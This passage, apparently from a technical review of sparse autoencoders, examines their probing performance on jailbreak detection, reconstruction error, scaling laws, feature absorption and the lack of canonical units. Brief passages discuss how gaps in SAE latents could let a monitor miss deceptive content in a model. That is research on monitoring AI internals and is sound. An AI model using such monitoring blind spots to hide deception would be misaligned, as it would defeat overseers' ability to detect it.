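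An invented example with two dimensions and three concepts shows how this happens. Concept 1 points along (1, 0), concept 2 along (0, 1) and concept 3 along (−1, −1). Two concepts are present at a time, and the task is to say whether concept 1 is stronger than 0.5. In the training data, concept 2 appears with either concept 1 or concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 never appear together. A probe that reads only the first number of the activation makes no mistakes on these data, because that number equals the strength of concept 1 when concept 1 is present and is negative when concept 3 is present.

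Now concepts 1 and 3 appear together for the first time, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.6. The activation is

$$0.9\,(1,0)+0.6\,(-1,-1)=(0.3,\,-0.6)$$

The probe outputs 0.3, which wrongly indicates that concept 1 is weak or absent. A method given the three directions can search for two concepts whose directions, multiplied by positive strengths, add up to (0.3, −0.6). Only concepts 1 and 3 do, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, so the search gives the right answer for a combination that was not in the training data.

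Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this kind of test with between 50 and 10,000 artificial concepts. A search that used the true directions classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly at every size. With up to about 500 concepts, a search that used directions a classical algorithm had learned from data scored 92%, against 83% for a linear probe. With more concepts, the algorithm learned poor directions and did worse than the probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size. Many of the directions they learned were badly wrong, and replacing the SAE's encoder with a search over the same directions did not meaningfully help.

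In these experiments a perfect dictionary would have won easily, and the SAEs lost because their dictionaries were bad. This goes against Marks's expectation, but the set-up favoured the dictionary, because the label depended on a single true concept and every activation really was a sum of a few concept directions. It is unclear whether "harmful intent" is related as simply to the concepts in Gemma.

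The same researchers also tested the methods on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, where the differences were small. Averaged over eight text-classification data sets, the classical algorithm scored 95.8%, a linear probe 95.6% and an SAE 94.6%. The test texts were of the same kind as the training texts, so these scores don't measure how well the methods handle new combinations. The researchers knew of no public benchmark that holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text.

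*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used more realistic artificial data. It packed 16,384 concepts into 768 dimensions, made some concepts tend to occur together, and arranged others in hierarchies, so that a narrow concept could be present only if a broader one was. SAEs made poor probes here too, although the data was built to satisfy the assumption behind them. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, too few to give every concept its own, but the researchers chose that width because real SAEs are probably also too small for the models they are applied to.

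So current SAEs lose even in some settings where a good dictionary should win. This doesn't prove that the same thing happened with the jailbreaks, but it makes it harder to attribute that loss entirely to the choice of test.

### What the lost information explains

A commenter on the DeepMind post thought that SAE probes were bound to lose for a simpler reason. An SAE computes its latents from the activation and reconstructs the activation imperfectly, so the latents must hold less information. In symbols, if $y$ is the label, $x$ the activation and $f(x)$ the latents, then

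$$I(y;f(x))\le I(y;x)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The same limit applies to the reconstruction, since the SAE computes that from the latents. The commenter added that latents are basically linear, so an SAE probe can learn only some of the functions that a linear probe can.

The inequality is correct, but the addition is not quite right, because the ReLU step lets an SAE probe compute things that a linear probe cannot. Suppose two latents depend on the same quantity $u$, one active above 0 and the other above 1. The combination $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u-1)$ is positive only when $u$ lies between 0 and 2. A linear probe can separate high values of $u$ from low ones but can't pick out a middle range.

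The inequality also has little bearing on generalisation. It limits the best possible classifier on one kind of data, whereas a real probe learns from a limited sample and is then applied to data of another kind. If every harmful request in the training data ends with a full stop and no harmless request does, a dense probe may learn to rely on the full stop. A representation that had lost punctuation would contain less information, but a probe trained on it might do better on new requests. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped for this kind of trade-off.

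The dense probes that Smith and colleagues trained on SAE reconstructions show how much the loss matters. They lost almost nothing on data like their training data, but out of distribution their AUC was 0.048 and 0.039 lower than that of the probe on the original activations. They ranked roughly one harmful-harmless pair in 20 or 25 wrongly, compared with one in a thousand for the original probe.

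This is harder for Marks to explain than the results with a few latents. A dense probe on the reconstruction can use every direction in it, not just a small set of concepts, so the claim about classifiers doesn't apply and the loss comes from the SAE. The SAE kept nearly everything the probe needed for familiar data but lost something that mattered for new jailbreaks. The failure was still much smaller than the information argument might suggest, because a probe on the reconstruction ranked about 95% of the pairs correctly.

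### Why the probe for harmful intent failed

Smith and colleagues distinguished three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is found only in the training examples and doesn't help with fresh examples of the same kind. A spurious correlation, such as the full stops above, works on fresh examples of the same kind but fails when the data change. True signal works in both cases. Their SAE probes did nearly perfectly on fresh examples of the same kind, which ruled out noise, so the probes must have relied too much on spurious correlations. The team had four ideas about why.

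One possible explanation was that harmful intent, as the data sets' creators define it, is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. In that case even a perfect SAE would not give a good probe with few latents. The team saw this as a possible fundamental problem with SAEs, since people want to detect things like harmful intent. This explanation could also mean that harmful intent is vague and depends on the labellers' values, but then it is surprising that a linear probe generalised so well.

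Two other possible explanations involve poor SAE quality. The SAEs might have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely, or their dictionaries might lack some of the necessary directions, so that a probe has to approximate them with the available latents. Better training might fix either problem. The losses on reconstructions support an explanation of this kind for at least part of the gap.

The last idea was that an SAE may represent spurious patterns as cleanly as real ones. If it had one latent for violence and another for full stops, a probe that uses only a few latents might pick either. Someone could then read the descriptions and remove the irrelevant latents. The team had in effect already done something similar when it cleaned its data.

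Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true at once, but did not separate them experimentally. Two small experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues on other tasks help to do so.

### The living-room latent and the pruned probes

One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent, automatically described as "mentions of living rooms", with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. To find out why, they had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any of the translations, and it was not active on the French one.

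This latent was relevant to the task and nearly perfect on English, so irrelevant patterns cannot explain its failure. It responded to something narrower than its description. The SAE might be at fault, if the model has a general concept of living rooms at that layer and the dictionary lacks a good latent for it. Or the model might represent the English phrase separately, in which case the latent is accurate and the description is wrong. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to several languages, so SAE latents are not always tied to one language.

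The commenter who made the information argument illustrated the second possibility with "schmarmful intent", a concept the model might use that matches the benchmark's definition of harmful intent almost all the time. A probe on that latent would do badly on the benchmark even though the latent describes the model correctly. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign troops have a slightly different idea of honour. The general can predict their behaviour better by understanding that idea, even while wanting them to follow another. The commenter therefore suggested testing whether SAEs can be used to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it. That would be a fairer test of whether SAEs find the model's own concepts, though it would not answer Nanda's practical complaint.

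In the second experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues tried to remove spurious latents. They chose three tasks on which SAE probes had performed poorly when the data changed, and took the eight latents that best separated the training examples in each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the latents, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance, with instructions to put spurious ones lower. For the living-room task, o1 put "mentions of living rooms" first and a latent for materials used in scientific experiments last. The researchers then built probes from the one to eight highest-ranked latents.

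Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised the AUC on the changed data by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. For the third task, identifying whether a historical figure was a politician, the preprint states that the AUC "increases by 0.077 after pruning" but concludes that the task needs all eight latents. That conclusion makes sense only if the AUC fell, so "increases" should probably read "decreases".

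Even the two clear gains were small compared with the losses. The living-room latent alone scored 0.64 on French, so the probe with all eight latents must have scored about 0.62. Pruning therefore recovered only a small part of the drop from 0.99. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that spurious correlations were not the main reason for the failures and that the latents themselves did not generalise.

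The pruning experiment also comes close to what Marks called a fair test, since it used the meaning of the latents to decide which to keep, though a language model did the judging. The weak result is therefore some evidence against SAEs even by his standard. That evidence is limited, since it comes from three tasks that the researchers chose because SAE probes had failed on them. The automatic descriptions were also sometimes unreliable. In the same study, the best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". A judge who saw only that description would probably have discarded the latent.

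### Evidence against SAEs and evidence against interpretability

Marks thought researchers were drawing some wrong lessons from the negative results, and he sorted the evidence by which beliefs it should change. In his view, if SAEs reconstruct activations poorly or their latents are not crisp, people who expected otherwise should think less of SAEs specifically.

The conclusion is more complicated when SAEs first appear to be the best method for a task and someone then finds a simpler one that works as well. The original success becomes weaker evidence for SAEs, and interpretability as a whole looks less important because its methods beat the alternatives less often than people thought. How much weight each lesson deserves depends on the simpler method. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues showed that they could also find spurious patterns in a data set by looking at which texts most activated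 a linear probe. Marks considered this use of a probe arguably interpretability, so the result mostly moved credit from SAEs to another interpretability method.

Marks thought that when an obvious method from outside interpretability beats SAEs, people should almost always conclude that interpretability is less needed than they had believed. He counted most uses of linear probes as such methods, even though probes read the model's activations, because nobody examines the direction the probe has learned and people "are just using the probe as a classifier". By this rule, the main results on harmful requests and on the 113 data sets count against interpretability in general.

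One of the DeepMind researchers agreed with most of this and had already moved from mechanistic interpretability to other work on model internals and evaluations, but still thought SAEs were underperforming given the effort the field had put into them. Another participant largely accepted Marks's two lessons, but thought interpretability was worth pursuing because methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs might stop being good enough.

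Marks's rule is reasonable for deciding how much to invest in interpretability. A company that wants to block harmful requests can use a probe without knowing what its direction means, and a better SAE might not change that. But sorting results by the kind of baseline can hide faults in the SAE. DeepMind's dense probe falls outside interpretability by Marks's definition, yet the same kind of probe performed worse when given the SAE's reconstruction as input. That result counts against SAEs by his own first criterion.

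## The error that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained, and whether scale removes it

DeepMind's dense probe did worse on the SAE's reconstruction because an SAE never rebuilds an activation completely. The part it misses is the reconstruction error, $e=x-\hat{x}$, which researchers also call dark matter. Relative to the activation, real SAEs have much larger errors than the (0.1, 0, 0.1) in the worked example about San Francisco. Defenders reply either that bigger dictionaries will shrink the error or that researchers can leave it in place while studying the rest of the activation.

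### How a good reconstruction can still harm a model

Researchers usually report the share of the variance in the activations that an SAE explains. An SAE that always outputs the average activation explains 0%, and a perfect one explains 100%. This measure gives most weight to the directions that vary most, which may not be the ones that most affect the model's output. Suppose an activation has two numbers, with variances of 95 and 5, and the later layers use only the second to choose between "yes" and "no". An SAE that copies the first number exactly and always gives the average for the second explains 95% of the variance, but if its output replaces the activation, the model's choice no longer depends on the input.

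A more direct test, used in the early SAE papers, is to put the reconstruction into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, ran this test on Google DeepMind's SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. They had trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention heads, on the outputs of the blocks of neurons, and on the residual stream, the running total to which both kinds of component add their results. The unexplained variance was roughly the same in all three places, but reconstructions of the residual stream consistently worsened the predictions more. That makes sense, since the later layers receive all their information about the text from the residual stream.

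Even this test can overstate how good a reconstruction is. A common score compares the increase in loss from using the reconstruction with the increase from setting the activation to zero. If a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 with zeros and to 2.18 with the reconstruction, the score is (12.0 − 2.18) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 98.2%. Setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

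In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, and it scored 98.2%. They thought it more natural to ask how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as badly as GPT-4 does with the SAE's reconstruction in place. It would take 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This may sound worse than it is, because language models improve slowly with compute, and a model trained with a tenth as much can still be quite good. However, the researchers replaced the activations at only one layer.

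It is less clear whether SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that they damaged predictions more than random changes of the same length. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes two later studies that instead compared the errors with changes pointing from one real activation towards another. In that comparison, the errors did not seem unusually harmful.

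### What the error consists of

Engels and colleagues wanted to know what the error is made of. They took published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and collected about 247,000 activations. On 150,000 of these they fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error from the activation, and they tested it on the rest. The map divides the error into two parts:

$$e=Bx+(e-Bx)$$

The first part, $Bx$, is the linear error, and whatever the map cannot predict is the nonlinear error.

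Dividing the error into linear and nonlinear parts is useful because different faults should appear in each. If the dictionary has no direction for a rare concept, that piece of the activation remains unchanged in the error, and a linear map can recover it fairly well. If the dictionary has the direction but the latent stays at zero whenever the concept is weak, the error appears below a threshold and vanishes above it, which no linear map can reproduce. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the linear error consists mostly of what the SAE has not learned, and the nonlinear error mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces.

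The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. Its predictions pointed in quite different directions from the activations, so it was not just correcting for shrinkage. The size of the error was even easier to predict. Small and larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly.

At the middle layers of two Gemma models, wider dictionaries had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant when the number of latents active per token (L0) did. At other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although there were too few SAEs to be sure of the trend. It also fell when L0 was higher. So the finding that part of the error doesn't shrink with scale applies to middle layers at a fixed sparsity, and it was tested only up to widths of about a million latents.

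The nonlinear error affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The one for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These differences are small, and an SAE that explains 41% of the nonlinear error's variance has found some structure in it, so the two parts seem to differ more in degree than in kind.

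To check their interpretation of the two parts, Engels and colleagues ran the analysis on artificial activations, which were the reconstructions of an existing SAE. They added random noise to the activations to represent content that no sparse dictionary can capture, or to the SAE's output to represent its own mistakes. Their estimates tracked the two amounts of noise closely, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. However, the method failed on activations built from random directions. Their account of what each part contains is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but it depends on real activations resembling the SAE reconstructions used in the test.

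When they extrapolated the trends to very wide dictionaries, some linear error also remained. They attribute it to a dense component, meaning content spread over too many directions for a few active latents to describe.

### What the scaling laws predict

The scaling defence starts from the fact that SAEs improve predictably as they grow. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the unexplained share of the variance, where $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ the number active on each token:

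$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\ln n}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not contain $n$ at all, so it is a floor that extra latents cannot lower. With 128 active latents the formula comes to about $2.14\,n^{-0.22}+0.18$, which gives these values:

| Latents | Part that shrinks | Floor | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
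| 16 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

By this formula, about three quarters of the error at 16 million latents comes from the floor, and a dictionary about 60 times as large would reduce the total only from 0.23 to 0.20. Quadrupling the number of active latents to 512 would lower the floor by about a tenth, but the description would be harder to read, and the formula holds only while $k$ is small.

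Nobody has observed the floor directly, and the last row of the table goes far beyond the sizes that Gao and colleagues trained. They weren't sure beforehand that there would be a floor, but included one because it made the formula fit much better. They thought it might come from unstructured noise or some other kind of structure in the activations. Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using different models and a different method, which makes a floor more believable, though both groups had to extrapolate.

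The scaling defence is stronger if SAEs don't have to explain everything. Gao and colleagues found that larger SAEs were generally better in other ways too. For example, they were more likely to have a latent that matched one of 61 known concepts, and their latents were easier to describe with simple patterns of tokens. They also kept all but 7% of their 16 million latents in use, a far larger share than in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. They acknowledged that many GPT-4 latents still fired on mixed content, but thought that better techniques and more scale might solve this.

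But Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held constant, larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as latents were added. A dictionary size that is adequate for one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next, larger generation.

Templeton and colleagues also found a power law on Claude 3 Sonnet, where training loss fell with compute when they chose the best balance between more latents and longer training. They used this trend to plan the run with 34 million latents, but thought it quite likely that they were still "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the concepts in the model. Finding all of them in every layer would take much more compute than training the model did, which they said would not be tenable without far more efficient methods.

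### Rare concepts

Part of this difficulty is that most concepts are rare. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found that their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. To see what determines whether a concept gets a latent, they took 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each name occurred in text like the SAE's training data.

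In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so the threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training data must also grow in proportion.

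This argument is about cost, so in principle more spending could resolve it. The missing latents also add less to the error than their number suggests. In the researchers' example, an SAE with no latent for New York City can still represent it by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". The reconstruction keeps the information, but someone searching the list of latents for New York City will not find it. That leaves a gap in any safety case that depends on the list, even if the error is small.

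### Curved structures

A different problem arises if some concepts need more than one direction. A model might place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Engels and others had already found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. Researchers call such curved shapes feature manifolds.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), Eric Michaud and others trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that extra latents kept reducing the loss slightly, because the SAEs covered the circle with more and more directions. On a circle of radius 1, four latents pointing right, left, up and down can reconstruct every point perfectly with at most two active at a time. A point halfway between right and up needs two activations of 0.71, so its L1 penalty is proportional to 1.41. A latent that points straight at it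 needs an activation of only 1. Averaged over the circle, the penalty falls from 1.27 with four latents to 1 with infinitely many. Since four latents already reconstruct the circle perfectly, any more only reduce the penalty.

These small reductions in loss can outweigh the benefit of learning a rare concept. Suppose a curved structure is present on one token in 100, and one more latent for it lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.0001. The average loss per token then falls by a millionth. A latent for a concept found once in ten million tokens lowers the average by only a tenth as much, even if it lowers the loss by 1.0 whenever the concept appears. Training would then favour a latent for another slice of the circle, and the dictionary could grow enormously without learning many new concepts.

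An experiment on a single circle cannot show how often this happens in real models, which depends on how many curved structures they contain and how quickly extra latents stop reducing the loss. But because it can happen, a falling loss is poor evidence that a larger dictionary is getting closer to a complete list of features. In an extreme case that Gao and colleagues mention, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token would explain nothing, yet it could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each one.

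### How much the encoder is to blame

Some of the error may come from the way an SAE computes its latents. The ideal procedure, called sparse coding, would search the dictionary for the few latents and values that best reconstruct each activation. That search is slow, so an SAE's encoder computes every latent in a single pass, with the same weights for every activation.

In the earlier example with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), an encoder with the weights (1, 0) gave concept 1 a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.9 when concept 3 was also present. The weights (1, −1) give the correct strength in that case but the wrong one when concept 1 appears with concept 2. If their strengths are 0.9 and 0.5, for instance, the activation is (0.9, 0.5) and the encoder outputs 0.4 for concept 1 instead of 0.9. A search over pairs of directions gets both cases right.

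If this were the main source of dark matter, a better search over the same dictionary would remove most of it. Engels and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B with gradient pursuit, which builds up a set of latents step by step for each activation. They allowed it as many latents as the original encoder used. The unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed.

That result counts against the idea that the nonlinear error comes mainly from the SAE's mistakes, at least if those are encoder mistakes. Slightly wrong directions in the dictionary could explain the result, because no search can find the right answer among wrong directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues met the same problem on artificial data. The test is also limited because gradient pursuit is an approximation and the dictionary had been trained together with the weaker encoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues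 note that researchers were still reporting an encoder gap in 2026, and add that closing it would not prove that the resulting latents match the intended concepts.

### Wider dictionaries for Gemma 3

Gemma Scope 2 is a large test of scaling SAEs on open models. It covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs for every layer and widths of up to about a million latents on the residual stream at four layers of each model. For the one-billion-parameter model, McDougall and colleagues plot the error against sparsity and width. SAEs that were wider or had more active latents left less error, and their automated interpretability scores were not significantly worse. This supports the modest form of the scaling defence. McDougall and colleagues did not express the damage to the model's performance as lost pretraining compute, so their results can't be compared directly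 with the 10% figure for GPT-4.

The team still lists as open problems how much SAEs miss, how much this matters in practice, and whether anyone can find the "dark matter" of truly nonlinear concepts. On the download page for the chat model with four billion parameters, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the team generally recommends SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 latents, although SAEs with a million are also available there.

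Two features of the release reduce the error without adding latents. For a few SAEs, the team added a short final round of training that also penalises changes in the model's predictions, so that the SAE uses its limited latents for what the model uses. Many of the transcoders have a direct linear path from input to output alongside the latents, which lowers the unexplained variance at a given sparsity. Engels and colleagues had suggested adding a similar path to SAEs, a small dense channel for content that the latents do not capture. However, content that passes through such a path isn't divided into readable concepts.

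Progress on the error is easy to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin followed several SAEs through training and found that none of the quality scores he tested separated them as clearly and steadily as the squared reconstruction error did. This error is only loosely related to what researchers want from an SAE, but because they can measure it so precisely, small improvements in it are tempting to pursue.

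### Keeping the error in the model

Researchers who want to study or change one concept do not have to accept the damage that a reconstruction causes. They can compute the error and add it back after making their change. Lamsiyah and colleagues write this as

$$h'=b+Dz'+e=h+D(z'-z)$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $b$ the decoder's constant, $D$ the dictionary, $z$ the latents' original values and $z'$ their edited values. If nobody edits anything, $z'$ equals $z$ and the activation stays exactly as it was, however bad the SAE is.

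In the San Francisco example, switching off latent 4 and using the plain reconstruction gives (0, 0, 1.0). With the error kept, the result is

$$(1.9,\,2.4,\,1.1)-3.0\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)=(0.1,\,0,\,1.1)$$

Any change in the model's answer now comes from removing the latent, not from the SAE's failure to reconstruct everything else. This is a good answer to the complaint that SAEs badly degrade the models they are applied to. A researcher who steers a model or tests what a latent does can use an SAE that explains only 70% of the variance, as long as the relevant latent is good.

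But the error that stays in the model may contain some of the concept the researcher wants to remove. In the example, the remaining (0.1, 0, 1.1) still has a component of 0.06 along the San Francisco direction, because the SAE underestimated the latent's value. A component this small hardly matters here, but the error could matter when someone wants to delete hazardous knowledge and much of that knowledge lies in it.

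The edit can also produce activations unlike any that occur in normal use. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing the edit with other changes of the same size and with values that the latent takes naturally. Even a successful edit may not reveal how the model normally reaches its answer. They describe a case from Aleksandar Makelov and others in which changing an activation along one direction altered the model's answer through a route that had been inactive before the intervention.

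Circuit analysis, which traces how latents in one layer affect those in later layers, uses the same idea. In the sparse feature circuits that Marks and others introduced in 2024, the graph has nodes for both latents and errors. Each error node carries the influence of everything the SAE left unexplained at that point in the model. If the error nodes have little effect on an answer, the latents may give a nearly complete account of it, while a large effect shows that much of the explanation is missing.

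Engels and colleagues tried to explain some of this error by predicting it at one layer from the SAE outputs of the components that feed into that layer. Their predictions accounted for up to about 10% of the total error, which may help in tracing circuits but leaves most of each error node unexplained.

The reply therefore works for people who want to test or edit particular latents, but it does little for people who hope to list everything a model represents. Keeping the error preserves the model's behaviour, including any behaviour that depends on concepts hidden in the error. The safety case about deception, for example, would also have to cover whatever the error nodes contain.

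## Split and absorbed concepts, and whether better designs fix them

Even an SAE that rebuilt every activation perfectly could divide activations into misleading pieces. The milder form of this is feature splitting, where one concept in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. The three base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 are an early example. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described an SAE with one latent for tokens beginning with a capital L and another for tokens beginning with a lower-case l. They did not consider this much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and the finer division is sometimes more useful.

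A second pattern, which they named feature absorption, worried them more. One of Google DeepMind's SAEs for the small model Gemma-2-2B has a latent that seems to stand for words starting with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short", which activates a latent for that specific word instead. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the first latent would have no reason to suspect an exception.

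### Why training rewards absorption

Suppose "starts with S" lies along the direction (1, 0) and "the word short" along (0, 1). The activation for "snake" is then (1, 0), and the activation for "short" is (1, 1), because "short" also starts with S. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct both activations perfectly in two ways.

| | Direction of latent 2 | Values on "snake" | Values on "short" | L1 penalty on "short" |
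|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Latent 1 has the direction (1, 0) in both cases. With absorption, latent 2 supplies all of (1, 1), so latent 1 must be inactive on "short" or the reconstruction would overshoot. Encoder weights of (1, −1) for latent 1 can achieve this, since they produce 1 on "snake" and 0 on "short". The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favors the version in which latent 1 fails to fire on "short".

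There is no barrier on the way to this solution either. If latent 2 takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the "starts with S" direction, the penalty on "short" is

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 through 1.62 at the halfway point to 1.41. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for an SAE whose directions can have any length and whose penalty ignores that length. In their version the penalty falls from 2 to 1, so the incentive is even stronger.

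Absorption depends on one concept implying the other. In a toy experiment with four artificial concepts, the SAE learned all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When the second concept could occur only together with the first, the latent for the first stopped responding whenever the second was present. The effect was weaker when the second concept came with the first 95% of the time, with the first latent's value dropping from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present.

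Replacing the L1 penalty does not help. A TopK or BatchTopK SAE has a fixed number of active latents, so covering "short" with one latent instead of two lets another latent be active. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy BatchTopK SAE.

### Spelling tests on real models

"A is for Absorption" measured absorption in language models using the first letters of words, because the right answers are known. It gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. For each letter, it trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word and found the SAE latent that most resembled the probe.

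No SAE matched the probes at recognising first letters. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents were seldom wrong when they fired but missed many words, while in SAEs with many active latents they missed few words but were often wrong. The "starts with S" latent had an F1 score of 0.81, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its activations that were correct) and recall (the share of S-words it caught).

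The SAE still held the information about the first letter of "short" when the general latent for S missed the word, because the latent for "short" carried it. The team tested this by switching off the latent for "short", which greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the part of that latent's direction that lay along the probe for S. The latent for "short" was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe as the general latent was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much.

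They counted a case as absorption if the probe detected the letter, all the latents for that letter were inactive, and a single other latent pointing partly along the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. This strict definition leaves out cases where the general latent activates weakly or where several latents produce the effect together. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents, so enlarging a dictionary to reduce reconstruction error can make absorption worse.

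Absorption is easy to find with first letters, because a latent for any particular word also implies its first letter. We therefore can't infer from the spelling results how often a latent for deception or harmful requests would fail to activate when it should. But the sparsity penalty favors absorption for any broad concept with common special cases. If deception often appeared in the training data as phishing emails, an SAE could reduce its penalty by giving those emails their own latent and leaving the general deception latent inactive.

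Splitting and absorption affect both monitoring and editing. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive latent does not mean the information is absent. Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and activating the latent for another. In the best SAEs this often worked, but the averages included some words for which the answer changed completely and others for which it did not change at all.

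### Latents that miss similar texts

Absorption is one reason a latent might fail to fire when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured such failures whatever their cause. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten texts similar to 15 fragments that had activated a latent. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. The method doesn't use a written description of the latent, so a poor description can't make the latent look insensitive.

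They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents. Most of the latents tested did well. Of 1,347 with high scores for automated interpretation, 82 fired on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, looked at 62 new texts that had failed to activate their latents. The judges rated 79% of them indistinguishable from texts that did activate the latent, compared with 83% for genuine examples, so most of the misses were real failures to detect the concept.

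About 6% of readable latents failed half the time. That share is modest, but it probably understates the problem, because the researchers left out latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples and those that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled remained. Like absorption, average sensitivity got worse in wider SAEs, and this held across seven SAE designs.

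### The search for a canonical set

Splitting would be harmless if it eventually stopped, because an SAE of the right size might then contain each of the model's concepts once, undivided. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (the units can't be divided further). They tested for completeness and atomicity in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

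To test whether smaller SAEs were complete, they added latents from larger SAEs to them, mainly on GPT-2 Small. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there. They could roughly predict which would happen from how closely the new latent's direction matched any existing one. When they compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close match in the smaller, including one for the phrase "make sure". Smaller SAEs therefore leave concepts out, as the London boroughs missing from the SAE latents for Claude 3 Sonnet also suggested.

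Larger dictionaries can instead merge separate concepts into one latent. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with six latents can learn one for each colour and each shape, and use two to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine can learn one for each combination and use only one at a time, which is sparser but hides that the model represents colour and shape separately.

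To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a first SAE. This "meta-SAE" represented each direction with about four of its own 2,304 units. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The units also resembled the latents of small SAEs trained directly on the model.

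The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the remainder may contain something specific to Einstein. A readable decomposition also doesn't prove that the model uses the parts separately. The result still makes it harder to argue that there is one right dictionary size, since the small dictionaries were incomplete and many latents in the large one were compounds. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist and advised people to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. They studied only two models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

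The third property, uniqueness, fails even among SAEs of the same size. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data from different random initial weights shared only about 30% of their latents.

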